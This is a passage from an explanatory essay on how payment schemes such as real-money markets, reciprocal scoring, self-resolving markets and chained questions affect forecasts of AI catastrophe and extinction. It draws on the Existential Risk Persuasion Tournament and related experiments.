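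TradeSports prices implied an average probability of 43.9% for the losing team, compared with 43.6% on NewsFutures, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The researchers also entered both sets of prices in a forecasting contest against 1,947 people, where NewsFutures came 11th and TradeSports 12th. The two sites' prices differed by 3.4 points on average, which suggests that traders weren't all copying the same bookmakers.

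Servan-Schreiber and colleagues suggest that two effects of using real money cancelled out. Real money gives people more reason to look for information, but it also gives rich people more influence, whereas traders on a play-money site become rich mainly by predicting well.

The study didn't assign people to the sites at random. NewsFutures also wasn't purely play money, because its richest players could bid for real prizes worth a few hundred dollars. Servan-Schreiber was NewsFutures' chief executive. The researchers warn that football fans already study the teams for fun and have little reason to hide their opinions. Fans also learn the result the same day, and none of these conditions holds for forecasts of AI extinction.

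Later comparisons favour real money somewhat more. Rosenbloom and Notz (2006) found real-money markets significantly more accurate than play-money markets on events outside sport. The real-money site Kalshi ranked above Manifold in wasabipesto's comparison, but the sites also differ in their users and rules.

### How reciprocal scoring works

Real money alone wouldn't fix a question about 2100, because the winners would still have to wait. With reciprocal scoring, forecasters get paid within weeks for predicting what other good forecasters will say. Karger and colleagues recommended this procedure in 2021:

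1. Recruit people with strong forecasting records and split them into two teams that can't communicate.
2. Ask everyone for a forecast, and let teammates share evidence.
3. Find the median forecast of each team.
4. Pay each person according to how close their forecast is to the other team's median.

Suppose each member of Team A receives $100 minus the squared distance, in percentage points, between their forecast and Team B's median. The five members of Team B put the chance of human extinction from AI at 1%, 2%, 3%, 6% and 10%, so their median is 3%. A member of Team A who enters 3% receives $100, someone who enters 10% receives $51, and someone who enters 0.1% receives $91.59. The lowest forecast scores best on Metaculus's extinction question, but under this rule it earns less than a forecast of 3%.

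Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 11/15* explains why this might produce honest forecasts. If every team expects the others to aim for accuracy, the most accurate answer is the natural one for them all to choose.

### A test with 1,284 people

In June 2021 Karger and colleagues tested the method on an online survey panel. They asked 1,284 people ten questions about 30 June, on topics including the oil price, Covid cases and the temperature in New York. They paid everyone $5 and randomly assigned each person to a group with five $100 prizes. In one group the prizes went to the most accurate people, in another to those closest to a panel of 17 superforecasters, and in the control group to the winners of a lottery.

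Both competing groups were more accurate than the control group. On the main measure, where lower is better, the median score was −0.53 for people rewarded for accuracy, −0.52 for those rewarded for matching superforecasters (reciprocal scoring), and −0.34 for the control group. The units are standard deviations of the control group's scores. On a second measure, which covered the whole range of each forecast, the reciprocal scoring group did slightly worse than the group rewarded for accuracy.

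The groups' answers also show how far the prizes moved the forecasts themselves.

| Median forecast for 30 June 2021 | Lottery | Prize for accuracy | Prize for matching superforecasters | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New Covid cases in New York City | 243 | 217 | 243 | 165 |
| New Covid cases in India | 117,391 | 118,030 | 121,739 | 75,362 |
| New Covid deaths in India | 2,667 | 2,406 | 2,464 | 1,565 |
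| Earthquakes of magnitude 1.5 or more | 126 | 130 | 133 | 180 |
| Price of a barrel of oil | $71 | $72 | $71 | $72 |

Neither prize moved the median by more than 11% from the control group's on any of the ten questions. On four questions, the superforecasters' median differed by 24% to 38% from that of ordinary people, though both groups were competing for accuracy prizes. The choice of forecasters therefore mattered more than the prize. The superforecasters also worked much harder, though, spending a median of over two hours on the survey compared with about 41 minutes for the ordinary people. Five $100 prizes in a group of 423 average only about $1.20 per person, and larger prizes might have moved the answers further.

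The superforecasters in the test were trying to predict outcomes that everyone would know within a month, so people who tried to match their forecasts were indirectly trying to predict those outcomes too. With a question about 2100, if nobody on either team will ever be scored on the outcome, only their own standards and their trust in each other keep them trying to predict it accurately.

Karger and colleagues had tried that harder version in the summer of 2020. Two teams of about a dozen forecasters with strong records estimated how 13 policies would change the number of American Covid deaths. The teams couldn't communicate, but they ranked the policies in a similar order, with a correlation of 0.83.

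The forecasters were less successful at predicting deaths. Their median forecast for 2020 was 280,000, but the actual number was almost 379,000, near the top of the middle half of their range. They forecast about 110,000 for 2021, but the country had already recorded almost 317,000 by late September.

### Does it just reward guessing the consensus?

Someone who believes the risk is 5% but expects the other team to settle on 2% will earn the most by entering 2%. In an anonymous survey after the Covid tournament, seven of 19 forecasters said they had sometimes entered something other than their exact belief. They put the difference at about 15% on average.

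Karger and colleagues reply that good forecasters should expect other good forecasters to find the truth. They imagine Anna, Bob and Charlie estimating how many people pandemics will kill in the next century. Each forecaster would enter zero with no effort, 100 million after a quick search, and 500 million after serious modelling. They win a prize only if all three answers match, so they could win by all entering zero. But if Bob and Charlie know that Anna always does the serious modelling, they have to do it too in order to win.

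Private information causes a similar problem. A forecaster who finds an article in a rare language might ignore it if the other team is unlikely to have seen it. Karger and colleagues recommend large teams, which are more likely to find such articles. If each of 50 people independently has a 10% chance of finding the article, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.5%.

These replies assume that careful work leads everybody to roughly the same answer. That is reasonable for Covid deaths but much less so for AI catastrophe, where sceptics and worried experts remained more than a hundredfold apart after weeks of debate in 2023. Reciprocal scoring removes the long wait, but it makes each person's best-paid answer depend on who else is taking part. A worried expert who knows that the other team consists of sceptics can predict that they will arrive at a tiny probability and will be paid for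 entering it, but would be paid for a high one if the other team were worried.

In Karger and colleagues' model, a forecaster who cares about both the prize and the truth enters a weighted average of what they believe and what they expect others to enter. Someone who believes the probability is 5%, expects others to enter 2%, and gives the prize three times as much weight as the truth would enter 2.75%.

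### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute used reciprocal scoring for forecasts of AI catastrophe in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022. The 169 participants were 89 superforecasters and 80 experts on AI, nuclear war, biological threats, climate or long-term risks in general. The organisers offered each participant between $2,000 and $10,000, depending on engagement and accuracy, and gave prizes for good written explanations.

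On questions about years after 2030, participants gave their own forecast and also predicted what the experts and the superforecasters would say, according to a post that Hadshar wrote with the institute. Those who predicted the others best received higher reciprocal scores. In the 2021 experiment, people entered one number, which served as both their forecast and their guess about others. With separate entries, a worried expert can give 20% as their own forecast and predict 1% for superforecasters without lowering their reciprocal score. But that score then doesn't directly reward people for getting their own forecast right.

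The table shows median forecasts for 2100. "Catastrophe" means the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, and "extinction" includes any fall in the human population below 5,000.

| Group | AI catastrophe | AI extinction |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters (88) | 2.13% | 0.38% |
| AI experts (29 or 30) | 12% | 3% |
| Superforecasters with the highest reciprocal scores (16) | 1.82% | 0.088% |
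| AI experts with the highest reciprocal scores (5) | 3% | 0.24% |

The AI experts' estimates were almost six times the superforecasters' for catastrophe and almost eight times for extinction. Both groups had the same payment rule, so a difference in payment rules can't explain the gap.

With a gap that large, the average forecast depends heavily on the mix of forecasters. If everyone gave their group's median for catastrophe, a crowd of 88 superforecasters and 30 AI experts would average 4.6%, while a crowd of 30 superforecasters and 88 AI experts would average 9.5%. A change in payment would have to roughly double everyone's forecast to have the same effect. The prizes in the 2021 experiment changed medians by a tenth or less, though on much easier questions.

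The same rule may still have motivated the groups differently. About half of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters, for whom forecasting tournaments were a familiar hobby. Experts who work on AI risk may also care more about how their published estimates look than about a prize. The two groups also differed in their social ties, with about 42% of all the experts having attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters.

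People who were better at predicting others also tended to give lower risk estimates. Counting only the top-scoring AI experts would cut that group's estimate of catastrophe from 12% to 3% without anyone changing their mind, though this would leave only five people. Hadshar cautions that the superforecasters' higher scores came from predicting other superforecasters, and that they were no better than the experts at predicting experts. Superforecasters are a small community who have discussed forecasts with each other for years, so their scores may partly reflect how well they know each other.

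### The same people without payment

After the tournament, the institute sent participants a survey that didn't reward accuracy. Both asked whether the world economy would grow by more than 15% in any year before 2100, a rate that would probably require transformative AI. Hadshar reports in a companion post that the superforecasters' median probability was 2.75% in the tournament and 3% in the survey, while the experts' fell from 16.9% to 10%. The experts' drop is hard to interpret because only ten of them answered the question in the tournament, compared with 58 in the survey.

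The survey also allows a rough comparison of forecasts of human extinction from AI. Superforecasters gave a 13% chance of artificial general intelligence by 2070 and, if it arrived by then, a 1% chance of human extinction by 2100, which multiply to 0.13%. In the tournament, the same superforecasters had put the chance of human extinction from AI at 0.225%. The AI experts' survey answers multiply to 1.2%, compared with 2% in the tournament.

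The survey figures should be somewhat lower even if payment had no effect, because they leave out AI that arrives after 2070. Even so, the paid and unpaid figures differ by less than a factor of two within each group, while the AI experts' figure is about nine times the superforecasters' with or without payment. This is weak evidence that payment matters less than who answers. It is weak because products of medians can mislead, ChatGPT came out during the survey period, and people who had spent months on their forecasts may have remembered them.

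### How the tournament's forecasts have done so far

By 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had resolved. Superforecasters and experts answering in their own fields were almost equally accurate overall, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk*. Individuals in both groups did worse than a simple forecast of no change, partly because many questions were about rare events that didn't happen.

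Both groups underestimated AI progress, superforecasters more than experts. Across four measures of that progress, superforecasters had given the outcomes that occurred an average probability of 9.7%, compared with 24.6% for experts. One of these outcomes was gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, which superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance and experts 8.6%.

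Participants' accuracy on the resolved questions had almost no correlation with their estimates of long-term risk, so it provides little reason to trust the experts' higher estimates more. More of the questions resolve in 2030.

### Markets that settle themselves

Srinivasan, Karger and Chen (2023), in *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes*, use a later forecaster in place of a second team. People arrive one at a time, see all earlier forecasts, and enter their own. After each entry, the market has a fixed chance of closing, such as 5%, so nobody knows who will be last. The final forecast then replaces the true outcome.

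Everyone except the last few people gains points for moving the market towards the final forecast and loses points for moving it away. The last few receive a flat fee. If the previous forecast was p, the new one is q and the final one is r, we can write the score as

100 × [r × log₂(q/p) + (1 − r) × log₂((1 − q)/(1 − p))]

Suppose the previous forecast is 10% and the final forecast is 4%. Someone who entered 5% gains 3.5 points, while someone who entered 0.1% loses 12.1. If the final forecast is 12% instead, the person who entered 5% loses 5.1 points. Repeating the previous 10% always scores zero, so a crowd can't gain points by copying it.

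Srinivasan and colleagues prove that honest forecasts are an equilibrium, meaning that nobody gains by lying if everyone else is honest. The proof assumes that forecasters are fully rational and indifferent to risk, start with the same beliefs, and hold independent pieces of evidence. Under these assumptions, the final forecast is the best informed because it draws on all the earlier ones.

For questions about AI extinction, the hardest assumption to defend is that forecasters share the same starting beliefs. If the last person to answer is a newcomer who ignores the earlier forecasts and enters 30%, earlier forecasters earn points for high forecasts. If that person were a sceptic, they would earn points for low ones. A change in who is answering could therefore affect forecasters' earnings as well as the published number.

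The paper offers a theory and describes earlier tests of this family of methods as limited, with mixed results. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) describes one apparent success, a market that correctly predicted 75% of the results when scientists repeated earlier studies. The repeat studies took so long that the organisers paid traders according to the final prices. But the traders had expected payment based on the actual results, so the market didn't test settling by price. The review argues that an ordinary market would be a bubble if everyone knew it would settle at its own final price.

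### Paying for what forecasters will say in five years

Another way to shorten the wait is to chain questions. In 2026, forecasters would predict what the aggregate for extinction by 2100 will be in 2031, and they would be scored that year. The next question would be about the aggregate in 2036, and so on until a final question about extinction itself. The closest published proposal, *Save 2050* (2026), would periodically score long-range forecasts against "the consensus of future forecasters", much as futures exchanges settle gains and losses daily. It has not yet been tested.

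Chained questions can reward honest forecasts if the future crowd responds to evidence as the forecaster would. Suppose a forecaster's estimate is 5% today, and they think new evidence has a one-in-four chance of raising it to 8% by 2031 and a three-in-four chance of lowering it to 4%. The weighted average of those two outcomes is 5%, so their current estimate is also their best prediction of their 2031 estimate.

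But the crowd in 2031 may consist of different people. A forecaster who expects alarmed newcomers to push the aggregate to 8%, whatever the evidence shows, has an incentive to enter 8% now. The forecast would then rise because of a change in the crowd that hasn't happened yet. Paying people for predicting a fixed panel's later answers would reduce this problem, as long as few members dropped out.

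The final question in the chain would still reward the lowest number allowed. Forecasters who expect this should predict that low number on the question before it, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier question back to 2026. The organisers could avoid this by using reciprocal scoring for the final question, but the answers would again depend on who was on the other team.

### Recent evidence and the missing experiment

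People seem to respond to scoring rules outside experiments. Hoga and Lehmann (2026), in *Time preference effects in forecasting*, used data from a forecasting tournament to study questions that can resolve at any time. They found strong evidence that forecasters overstate the chance that events will happen early, the bias that impatience should produce.

The distortion can be large in theory. Suppose someone thinks AI will reach a milestone within the next 20 years and considers every date equally likely, so their median is ten years away. If they discount later scores by 10% a year, their best entry under Hoga and Lehmann's formula has a median less than six years away. This bias could affect forecasts of when AI will arrive, but not forecasts of extinction.

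*Going All-In on LLM Accuracy* (2025) tested incentives on language models instead of people. Models that bet a fictional currency on their predictions were right 81.5% of the time, compared with 79.1% for models that didn't bet. The trial had only 18 runs, so the difference could be chance, and it is weak evidence of how people would respond.

No published experiment appears to have varied how people are paid for forecasts of AI catastrophe. The 2022 tournament came closest, but it paid everyone by the same rule, and the unpaid survey came later and had a different set of respondents.

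A direct test would randomly divide both superforecasters and AI experts into three groups. One would receive a flat fee, one would be paid for matching a sceptical panel, and one would be paid for matching a worried panel. All three would need identical wording and answer formats, since these can greatly affect forecasts. When the 2022 tournament's organisers surveyed the public, asking for odds instead of percentages lowered estimates of extinction risk by about six orders of magnitude. If the three groups gave similar answers, payment would be an unlikely explanation for a doubling on Metaculus. If the answers moved towards whichever panel people were paid to match, forecasts made under reciprocal scoring would need the same caution as those on the public sites.
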